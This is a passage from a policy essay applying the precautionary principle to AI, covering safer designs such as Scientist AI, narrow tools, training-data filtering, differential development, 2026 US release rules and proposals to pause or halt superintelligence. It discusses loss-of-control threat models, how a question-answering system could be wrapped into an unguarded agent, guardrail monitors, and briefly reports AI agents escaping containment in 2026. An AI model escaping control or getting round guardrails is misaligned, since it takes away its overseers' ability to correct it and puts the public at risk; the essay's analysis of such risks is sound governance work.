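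Boyer-Kassem's most important objection concerns trade-offs. Calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't make up for it, so anyone who accepts precaution in this sense will reject the Archimedean condition from the start. Peterson defended the proof in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), but conceded that the intuition behind that condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem quotes this concession in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) and concludes that the proof shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis, and that choosing between them depends on what people value, not on whether they are rational.

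Boyer-Kassem is right that the proof does not work against someone who rejects all such trade-offs, but that position is hard to maintain. Stefánsson points out that most people support research on artificial intelligence despite warnings that it could lead to catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer road deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. He calls the view that no benefit could ever justify any such risk too implausible to discuss seriously. Steel also says that defenders of precaution often dismiss absolutist readings as unfair.

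The planner can avoid the circle in two ways. One is to apply the least-harmful rule strictly to catastrophic risk and choose policy 1 whenever it is feasible and provides the required function, however large the benefits of the others. This rules out trade-offs that most people accept. The other is weighted scoring, which can't produce a circle because each policy gets a single total. But the planner would then choose policy 4 if its benefits were large enough, which gives up the special treatment of catastrophe that made the rule precautionary.

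### Tickner's six steps and Sandin's complaint

Tickner avoids these problems by describing precaution as a procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Tickner's "precautionary assessment" (2001), which has six steps:

1. Define the problem.
2. Identify the people who have a stake in it.
3. Decide who bears the burden of proof and responsibility.
4. Study the effects on health and the environment.
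5. Assess the alternatives.
6. Choose the precautions, and revise them as knowledge improves.

Sunstein's argument does not apply to this procedure, because none of the six steps forbids an option merely for being risky. Peterson's proof does not apply either, because the steps include no formula for ranking options, so officials can weigh each case individually.

Sandin objects that a procedure like this mixes precaution with so many other legal, moral and practical requirements that precaution soon becomes unrecognisable. Two agencies could follow all six steps with the same evidence, and one could ban a solvent while the other allowed it.

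Defenders answer that a principle, unlike a rule, states an obligation that people must then turn into specific rules for each context. That is a reasonable account of principles, but it makes Sandin's question more pressing, because defenders still have to say what the obligation is. An obligation to look at alternatives is weak. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, the US Forest Service could have examined every alternative to its ski resort and still accepted the loss of the whole deer herd.

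Adding the least-harmful rule to Tickner's last step would give the procedure a recognisable principle, but it would also bring back the problems of ranking and trade-offs. REACH partly follows this approach by allowing some authorisations only if there is no suitable alternative. The EU's judges could therefore annul the authorisation for lead chromates, even though the Commission had consulted its experts and asked about the alternatives.

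## Choosing which AI to build: safer designs and protective technologies first

The least-harmful rule can apply beyond chemicals. A company deciding which AI system to build can also state the function it needs, list the systems that would provide it and choose the least harmful feasible one.

Some AI researchers already reason similarly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control, perhaps for good, of very capable AI agents, which plan and act by themselves in pursuit of a goal. They think the precautionary principle exists for exactly such threats, where the likelihood is unknown and the possible harm is extreme. They conclude that the world needs "safer, yet still useful, alternatives to the current agency-driven trajectory".

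### What the system is for

According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies want to build systems that can do almost any task a human can do. If a company states that as its purpose, there is no alternative to a general agent, because a narrower system can't do all those tasks. A purpose this broad can rule out safer systems, just as German developers ruled out other harbours by defining their purpose very narrowly, as the dredging of one river.

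The list grows if the purpose is better medicine or faster science. To choose which molecules to test, a laboratory looking for new antibiotics might use a specialised program or a system that answers questions but takes no actions.

Winter argued that if a chemical does three jobs, two or three substitutes together should count as an alternative. Similarly, a hospital that wants AI to help read scans, plan operations and draft letters could buy three separate tools instead of one general system. But a general system can also take on jobs that nobody has thought of yet, which no bundle of tools can match. It is fair to ask whether the hospital needs this flexibility, much as the EU asks whether a use of a chemical is essential.

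The comparison also needs a baseline, which is harder to choose for AI than for a solvent that a workshop has used for years. The hospital could compare a new system with having no AI, with the systems already on sale, or with whatever the developer would otherwise release next. An agent with better safeguards may look safe compared with that next release but dangerous compared with having no AI. EPA lost its asbestos case in 1991 partly because it chose its baseline poorly.

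### A narrow tool where one would do

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, policing researchers Relins and Birks (2026) propose a rule much like alternatives assessment. They recommend that public bodies prefer a narrow tool, built for a single defined task, wherever one would solve the problem and the data and expertise to build it are available. A body that uses a general-purpose model instead should record why no narrow tool would do, so that it adopts the general model "because it is necessary, not merely convenient".

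Suppose a police force wants to sort incoming reports by urgency. Engineers can build a narrow tool by labelling past reports with the correct urgency and training a program to reproduce the labels. They can then count its mistakes on new reports and check whether it makes more mistakes for one ethnic group than another. Much of the safety work therefore happens while they build the tool.

With a general-purpose model, an officer only has to write an instruction, and nobody has to find out first how often the model is wrong. The output may be fluent prose, for which there is often no agreed standard of correctness. Relins and Birks point out that testing is hard even for computer code, which other programs can check automatically. They cite a 2025 study that found code that passed such checks was frequently still unfit for use.

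The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output. Relins and Birks think this works for a simple score, which an officer can weigh against what else they know about the case. But to find an error in a long written analysis, the officer has to do the analysis themselves, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

They base their rule on what people can measure, not on the precautionary principle, so the comparison with alternatives assessment is an interpretation, but the two are closely alike. Under the rule, a public body would state its need, look for a less risky way to meet it, and use the riskier one only if it found nothing else. A body that wanted the general model would also have to justify it, as an applicant does under REACH.

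But a tool whose harm is easy to measure doesn't necessarily do less harm. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has not always been safe in criminal justice. The National Research Council warned that firms might keep choosing worse chemicals just because scientists had studied them more, and police forces could make the same mistake with software. Relins and Birks answer that for general-purpose models, people lack even the methods to produce the missing evidence.

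That answer is convincing for long written assessments but less so for simple tasks. If the force limited a general model to replying "urgent" or "not urgent", it could test the model on the same labelled reports as the narrow tool. Relins and Birks would still treat the system as general-purpose, partly because the underlying model may have biases that standard tests miss and a new version may behave differently. Those are good reasons to test the model repeatedly, but the force should still compare its results with the narrow tool's.

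The rule might not change many decisions. Relins and Birks accept that there will often be no workable narrow tool, because the data are missing, the task is too new or the cost is too high. The public body would make that judgement itself, under pressure to save money. A UK government review put the savings from fully digitising public services, largely through AI, at more than £45 billion a year. (The two researchers would also pause operational police use of general-purpose models until there is better evidence.)

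### A system that answers but does not act

Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Removing any one of them should prevent most of the danger. A narrow tool, for example, is intelligent only within its speciality. Their proposal, Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

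It would have two parts. The first proposes theories that might explain the available data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and to theories that are simple:

weight of theory T ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits).

The second part answers questions by averaging over the theories. If the weights add up to 1, the probability of answer Y to question X is

P(Y | X) = the sum, over all theories, of (weight of T) × P(Y | X, T).

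Suppose two theories explain equally well how a new drug works. Under the first, a certain dose has a 90% chance of harming patients, and under the second, it has a 2% chance. Scientist AI would average the two and report 46%. A conventionally trained system might settle on the second theory and report 2%, which would be dangerously overconfident.

Scientist AI could use the same calculation to act as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that an agent's next action will do harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a set limit. This is a threshold test of the kind O'Brien disliked, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Using Scientist AI in place of an agent, rather than to supervise one, avoids that decision.

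Users would lose the convenience of a system that carries out a job from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues think science would lose little, because a system that predicts the results of experiments can also help people decide which ones to run. A firm that wants software to book travel or run a warehouse would lose much more.

In early 2025 Scientist AI was still a research plan. Related methods had worked only on specialised problems with short theories, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown they could be scaled up. They expect its answers to approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, but any real system would have to approximate them. As a first step, they planned to adapt an existing model into a guardrail, which offers weaker assurance.

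### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also keep the general design and remove some of the training data. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks to limit misuse, and this cuts the new model's score on a hacking test from 80% to 70%. That is still well above the 30% that the company's previous model scored.

Whether the filtered model counts as safer depends on the baseline. It scores 10 percentage points lower than the same model without filtering, but 40 points higher than its predecessor, so filtering prevents only a fifth of what would have been a 50-point rise. Filtering is an improvement if the company would otherwise have released the unfiltered model. But for anyone who could have kept using the old model, the new one is more dangerous, at least for hacking.

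A test score is only a rough guide to harm. Filtering that lowers the score slightly could still prevent the worst attacks if the model now fails the hardest tasks. Like a measure of a chemical's toxicity, the score also leaves out exposure. Exposure increases if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then run the model without supervision or try to train the missing knowledge back in.

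Filtering takes little away from most users, though security staff need some of the same skills as attackers to test their own systems. Like a drop-in chemical substitute, the filtered model is easy to adopt because it differs so little from the original. For the same reason, it probably keeps most of the original's other hazards, including the loss of control that worries Bengio and colleagues.

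| Option | How it would reduce harm | What users give up | Evidence available or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Testers can count its errors on its one task | Every other task, and the ease of writing an instruction | Error rates and biases of particular tools, some of them poor |
| Scientist AI | It has no goals and cannot act | Having a job done from start to finish | By early 2025, only related methods on small problems |
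| Filtered training data | The model knows less about attacks | Some legitimate security work | Needed: hacking scores with and without the filter, and for the previous model |

Nobody can reliably score the harm in each row, so the least-harmful rule can't yet rank all three options, but it can still settle some cases. If a tested narrow tool does what the antibiotics laboratory needs, the laboratory has little reason to accept the extra risks of a general agent. Under EU chemicals law, an alternative that works only in a laboratory doesn't count as available, so Scientist AI, as its designers described it in 2025, would not qualify as an option.

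### How a safer system could go wrong

Regrettable substitution could also happen in AI, and Bengio and colleagues describe how their own proposal, Scientist AI, might lead to it. A user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have another program carry out the answer, feed back the results and ask again. The combined system would be an agent, possibly one with no safeguards.

The condition for a good chemical substitution also applies here. Suppose an ordinary agent with safeguards does harm h = 6, Scientist AI does harm k = 1 when people use it as intended, and turning it into an unguarded agent adds harm d = 9. All these figures are invented. If p is the probability that this happens, switching reduces the expected harm only if

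p < (h − k) / d = 5/9.

A developer who assumes that nobody will convert the system sets p at zero, just as some assessors counted the untested hazards of new solvents as zero. Bengio and colleagues allow for the possibility of conversion. They would have a second copy of Scientist AI screen questions and answers, and they add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

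A safer component can also change how people behave. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI safety with car safety and warns that seatbelts and similar features can lead drivers to take more risks. An officer who believes a guardrail catches every dangerous action may stop checking what the agent does. The paper therefore argues that people can judge a system's safety only in the setting where they use it.

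A restriction that covers only one kind of technology can also lead to a bad substitution. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine governments banning AI models above a certain level after a series of disasters in the 2030s. By 2080, researchers have turned to computer emulations of human brains, which the ban allows. One emulation, Emma, is probably conscious, and the company that made her confines her, watches her and alters her goals to make her safe. A few people in the story warn that emulations could threaten humanity.

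Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to argue that making an AI safe could involve mistreating it. They don't present it as a case of regrettable substitution, but it resembles the switch from bisphenol A to bisphenol S. In both cases, developers switched to something the original concern didn't cover and reintroduced similar dangers, and in Emma's case they also added a new one.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

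Alternatives assessment compares only the options that are feasible now. If the safest design is still a research plan, the least-harmful rule lets companies keep building agents. Ashford met this problem in chemicals policy and wanted regulators to include among the options technologies that a strict measure might bring about. Differential development addresses the problem more generally by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

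Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought a feasible technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible to stop, because some country or company would break any ban. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves, since one breach could end human life.

People can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed delaying the use of dangerous technologies and speeding up the use of beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

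A simple model shows why the order matters. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives w years before the protection against it, and in each of those years there is a chance r of catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − (1 − r)^w.

If r is 2%, the risk is about 10% with a five-year gap and about 4% with a two-year gap. A government can shorten the gap by three years either by delaying the danger or by getting the protection sooner.

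Bostrom also rejected maximin for risks of this kind, because no option reduces the chance of human extinction to zero. He suggested making a good enough outcome, one without such a disaster, as likely as possible, which also requires comparing the options.

### Three kinds of protective technology

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted Bostrom's idea for governments, research funders and companies. The paper presents it as an addition to responsible innovation, an approach to steering new technologies towards public benefit, so treating it as a companion to alternatives assessment is again an interpretation. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) renamed the idea but kept its three kinds of protective technology. The AI examples in the table apply the papers' definitions to the options discussed above.

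| Kind | What it does | Ordinary example | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less harmful | Capturing carbon from a coal plant | Training an agent to follow its instructions reliably |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without changing the technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus | Repairing software before an AI can attack it |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Scientist AI in place of a research agent |

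Alternatives assessment applies directly only to substitutes, because only they provide the required function. A vaccine doesn't discover antibiotics, so the laboratory can't choose a vaccine instead of an AI agent.

The harm an option does depends on the option, a, and on the protective technologies society has, s, so we can write it as H(a, s). An alternatives assessor compares options while s stays the same. A defensive technology changes s, which may reduce the harm from many options at once, including those that other people choose. It can also change which option is best, if it protects people from one system much better than from another. A safety technology turns option a into a new version, which the assessor can add to the list of options, as with better ventilation in the metal workshop, but the safety technology can't go on the list alone.

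Scientist AI can be a substitute, when it replaces an agent in research, or a protective addition, when it supervises one. Sandbrink and colleagues describe differential development as "one lens which may help generate governance options", which decision-makers would then weigh more fully. Differential development is therefore most useful for coming up with options before they are compared.

### Technologies with both good and bad uses

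Many technologies help both defenders and attackers. Bostrom thought that a technology which helps both equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country develops it first. In software the two uses are hard to separate, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. A company that filters out material about attacks may still release a model that hacks better than its last one, because the new model is better at programming, an ability programmers want.

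Scientist AI has the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for it, one of which is helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely. If it worked, it might also help them build that AI sooner.

Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, replies in *Differential Technology Development* that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but disagree less about what would make it safer. Sandberg's example is quantum computers, which may one day break nearly all current encryption, so governments and companies are developing encryption that can withstand them. This works well because the threat is specific and the protection acts on it directly.

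### Effects that are hard to foresee

Inventors and officials have often misjudged new technologies. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was sure it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

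According to a commenter, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a similar argument, and also argues that dangerous technologies such as AI can protect people too and that those who steer technology have motives besides making the world better. The commenter doubts that this justifies moving ahead as fast as possible. That seems right, since unreliable predictions are also a reason to be unsure about going faster.

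Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb. Some AI risks meet these conditions too. Sandberg thought it very foreseeable that better language models would make new kinds of scams possible. But he warns that differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. General AI is such a technology, and a new use for it can spread quickly because people only need to copy an instruction.

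The principle can also lead to opposite advice. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help control other dangers such as nanotechnology. Bengio and colleagues want developers to avoid building superintelligent agents until someone knows how to make them safe. Both apply the same idea, but they disagree about whether superintelligence is mainly a protection or a danger. Sandberg reports that AI safety researchers still debate whether the risks of waiting justify a "cautious but speedy approach". Differential development can't settle the question, because people must answer it before they can apply the principle.

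### Competitors who build the dangerous version

If one company builds a safer system, a competitor may still build the dangerous one. Bostrom started from this problem, which is partly why he wanted to speed up protective technologies instead of relying on bans. One funder can be enough to get a protective technology started. If 20 funders each had an independent 10% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic makes dangerous projects hard to prevent, because one reckless developer is enough.

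This reply works better for defences than for substitutes. A vaccine protects people no matter who made the virus, but a safer AI system reduces harm only if people use it instead of the dangerous one. Nielsen (2024) therefore sees the main task as aligning a liberal society's institutions, especially the market, with differential development.

Solar power shows that this is possible. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total quantity shipped has doubled. After n doublings the price is

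starting price × 0.8ⁿ,

so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. But solar power needed years of support before it could compete on price.

National rivalry makes coordination harder. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an AI race would weaken safety and could end in war or in people losing control of AI. They also see little sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start the race it fears. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries.

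Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled when a country would deploy a risky technology before learning to reduce its dangers. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the lagging country is not very capable, the lagging country will not deploy the technology early unless it catches up. This offers some reassurance to a leading country that wants to take time over safety, but also gives it a reason to protect its lead.

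Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more independent and dangerous agents, but they hope countries would agree on limits more easily if safer systems could provide many of AI's benefits. This is plausible for medicine and science, where people mostly want reliable answers, but less so for armies and businesses that want the AI to do the work itself, which Scientist AI doesn't do.

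## Slowing AI deployment, and whether lighter restrictions would do

If companies won't choose safer AI systems on their own, a government can restrict how fast they develop and release the dangerous ones. Under the least-burdensome rule, it should use the lightest restriction that achieves its chosen level of protection, L. The options range from a duty to publish information to a worldwide halt.

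### Six restrictions, from light to heavy

The last column of this table gives an invented figure for the chance that AI still causes a catastrophe within 20 years. Suppose the chance is 10% with no restriction.

| Restriction | Intended protection | Main costs | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of what models can do and what goes wrong | People notice dangers earlier | Paperwork; trade secrets may leak | 9% |
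| Outside testing before release | Testers find dangerous abilities while the developer can still act | Weeks of delay | 7% |
| Staged release, to a few trusted users first | Fewer people can misuse the model, and defenders get a head start | Everyone else waits; the chosen users gain an advantage | 6% |
| Licensing | Officials can block a model | Longer delays; power for officials; small firms may give up | 4% |
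| Conditional pause, until developers meet a safety standard | Safety research can catch up | Benefits come later; work may move abroad | 3% |
| International halt | Nobody builds the most dangerous systems | Benefits forgone for years or decades; intrusive inspections | 1% |

A government that tolerates a risk of 10% need not restrict companies at all. If it tolerates 8%, it should require outside testing, because disclosure isn't enough and the other restrictions are more burdensome. At 5% it needs licensing, and at 2% only an international halt is enough. Officials could truthfully call any of these choices the least burdensome, so the rule can't be used to choose among them until somebody sets L, the level of risk to tolerate.

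A heavier restriction may not reduce risk more than a lighter one. If one country's licensing rules drive developers to a country with no rules, licensing could leave more risk than testing while also being more burdensome. Heavier restrictions also often include lighter ones, since officials can't license a model they don't know about. After a series of AI agents escaped containment in 2026, a director of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting.

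The least-burdensome rule counts only the burdens on the restricted parties, which is a serious limitation here. It leaves out, for example, the death of a patient while a useful medical AI system is awaiting approval. A government that ignores such losses will underestimate the harm of a long delay.

### What "minimally burdensome" leaves out

In an order of 11 December 2025, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of 50 conflicting state ones (Federal Register, 2025). Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* quotes the order's stated policy, which is to sustain America's global dominance in AI through such a framework.

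Neither statement sets a level of protection. Dominance describes the position of American companies, not how much risk the public should bear. If dominance is the objective and restrictions only slow American companies down, having no restrictions is the least burdensome way to achieve it.

A supporter could reply that the order was mainly about conflicting state laws. One national standard costs companies less than 50 different ones, whatever level of protection it provides. That is a good reason for a single standard, but Congress would still have to decide how strict to make it.

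### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed another order, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who noted that the order set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

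The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's publicly available version. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the government banned foreigners from using Fable. In practice, the public lost access to both models until 1 July.

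The rival company OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, and argues that companies now in effect need permission. The government has shown that it can act against the product of a company that refuses to cooperate. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics.

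An article in Just Security argues that the order should not be called licensing, because the president could not lawfully create a licence without authority from Congress and the courts would quickly stop any attempt. That describes the order's legal force well, but OpenAI still delayed its launch. Two episodes are too few to establish how the government will treat every model, though they suggest that "voluntary" is a misleading description.

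Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the government chose the lightest adequate restriction. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

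In the salmon dispute, the WTO's judges required Australia to state its level of protection. The American government has not stated one for AI, so outsiders can't tell whether a staged release would have been enough for Anthropic's models, as it apparently was for OpenAI's two weeks later. One difference is that Anthropic's Fable was already public, so the government could no longer limit who used it first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was less worried about safety than about its long feud with Anthropic. A published standard would have made that suggestion easier to test.

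Some critics want the framework to have more legal force. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order laid the basis for a workable system but should have made it compulsory. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. Openly adopted licensing along these lines could burden companies less than the current arrangement, because they would know the rules before they built a model.

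### The case for lighter restrictions

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, accepts that powerful AI carries real risks but warns that slowing it down does too. It argues that industry standards suit a changing technology better than government vetting because practitioners can revise them as they learn. Licensing may also protect large companies, which can afford the process, from new competitors. The James Madison Institute adds that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model is allowed to output.

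Another common argument is that restrictions help foreign rivals. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and drive foreign customers to Chinese companies.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that a lead gained by dropping safety rules doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little from racing, but it also can't keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long by restricting only its own companies.

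Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions, and they call resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence.

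Resilience affects how light a restriction can be. If hospitals and power companies can resist AI-assisted attacks, each model does less harm, so a milder restriction may reach the same L. This argument is most convincing for harms that come gradually or that people can repair, and less convincing for a disaster from which nobody recovers, because there would be no later chance to adapt.

### "Wouldn't a less costly plan work?"

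In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that lighter restrictions would not be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement would stop countries from building superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely, which might take decades.

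The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to use a monitored building to house any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025). Governments would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

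Scher and colleagues acknowledge their plan's drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of AI, industry and investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers over computing and researchers. Some steps in the argument that no lighter plan would do are stronger than others.

Many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But they don't say what level of risk would be acceptable, or estimate how much would remain under their own proposed agreement, for example from secret projects. EPA's 1989 asbestos ban failed in court partly because of a similar gap.

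They reject **licensing** because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system share human aims, so a regulator can't know which systems are safe to license. This objection applies to a regulator who approves systems on weak evidence. A cautious regulator could refuse every licence until the evidence improves, but that would amount to a halt.

**A pause by one country.** They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between just the two countries might gain a couple of years. Abiri's figures also suggest that leads are short, so this step seems sound for any pause that needs to last.

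**Limits on computing alone.** Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of k each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need only 10²² after

log 100 / log k years.

Scher and colleagues use k = 3, which means that after about 4.2 years a country could train a model at the edge of today's ban without any monitoring. Other estimates of k go as high as 60, which would cut the time to 1.1 years. Restricting research therefore seems necessary if the halt has to last for decades, though perhaps not if it lasts one year.

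Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The obvious lighter plan is a five-year pause that countries can renew. It would end unless governments agreed to extend it, whereas the halt Scher and colleagues propose would continue until governments agreed to end it. They have a reason to prefer the halt, since one reluctant country could block a renewal, but they don't show that a renewable pause would fail.

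**Better defences.** They think at least one new technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defences eventually catch up, attackers may have the advantage until then. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would presumably put more trust in adaptation. If this step is right, resilience could still be worth having, but it couldn't replace the halt.

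Scher and colleagues also considered a heavier plan, dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them. They rejected it because they think monitoring would be enough and would let people keep using existing models safely. The safety of those models has become less certain since they wrote, because in June 2026 the American government treated one existing model's hacking ability as dangerous enough to restrict. If officials were right, the agreement would also need to control the running of models, which Scher and colleagues call more invasive.

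Scher and colleagues' conclusion follows if governments tolerate almost no risk of extinction, the safety problem takes a long time to solve, and rivals stay close behind. Anyone who rejects one of these premises can consider lighter plans. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist, and they propose starting with measures that build trust, such as sharing information. Because the full agreement is not yet available, regulators can for now choose only among those early steps.

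### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes account of the people who would die during a delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive will die eventually without some medical breakthrough.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that superintelligent medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when

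(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best launch date is

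t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If this comes out at zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Rearranging the formula shows that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table lists some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column gives the stopping point from the rearranged formula.

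| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Waiting stops at a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

Here the calculation itself produces L, which is very lax when research is slow. In the model, if the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at a 69% risk of killing everyone is better than waiting longer, because waiting would prevent too few deaths to justify the delay.

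Bostrom also finds that the best delay usually gets longer if people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait. With the same discounting, a 50% risk and no safety progress, it becomes best never to launch. Assuming that life after superintelligence is better generally shortens the delay. So does giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

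### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom deliberately limited the model to people alive today and left future generations for later work. His 2003 research found that if future people count, even very long delays can be justified when they reduce the risk of extinction. Leaving out future people probably explains more of his disagreement with Scher and colleagues than any detail of the mathematics.

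The model also adds up life-years regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of humanity killed, so a launch certain to kill half of humanity scores the same as a 50% chance of killing everyone. Many people would refuse to let a developer kill half the population even if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. They could also reasonably object to developers taking the gamble for everyone without their agreement.

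In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Binder's earlier and simpler model, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), suggested that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent. It also suggested that selfish people would accept more, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

### Pausing late

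Bostrom's most useful result for policy is that the best time to pause is once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it can match people at all mental tasks. He expects safety research to speed up then because developers can study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pause in that case is 1.3 years.

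He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment. In that scenario, developers would still launch with a risk of about 10%, the level Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, assuming that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% risk would pass 80% of the time. Such tests can reveal a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Still, a developer does better by responding to the results than by fixing a launch date in advance. This supports a conditional pause, although Bostrom doubts that officials could define the safety standard precisely enough.

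He compares three ways to pause. The leading company could pause until a rival catches up, which needs no new government powers. A government could impose a moratorium, which would last longer but might exempt the military or become permanent. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad but would require a powerful enforcement system. Pausing too early could also discredit later warnings, and chips and algorithms could improve during a pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

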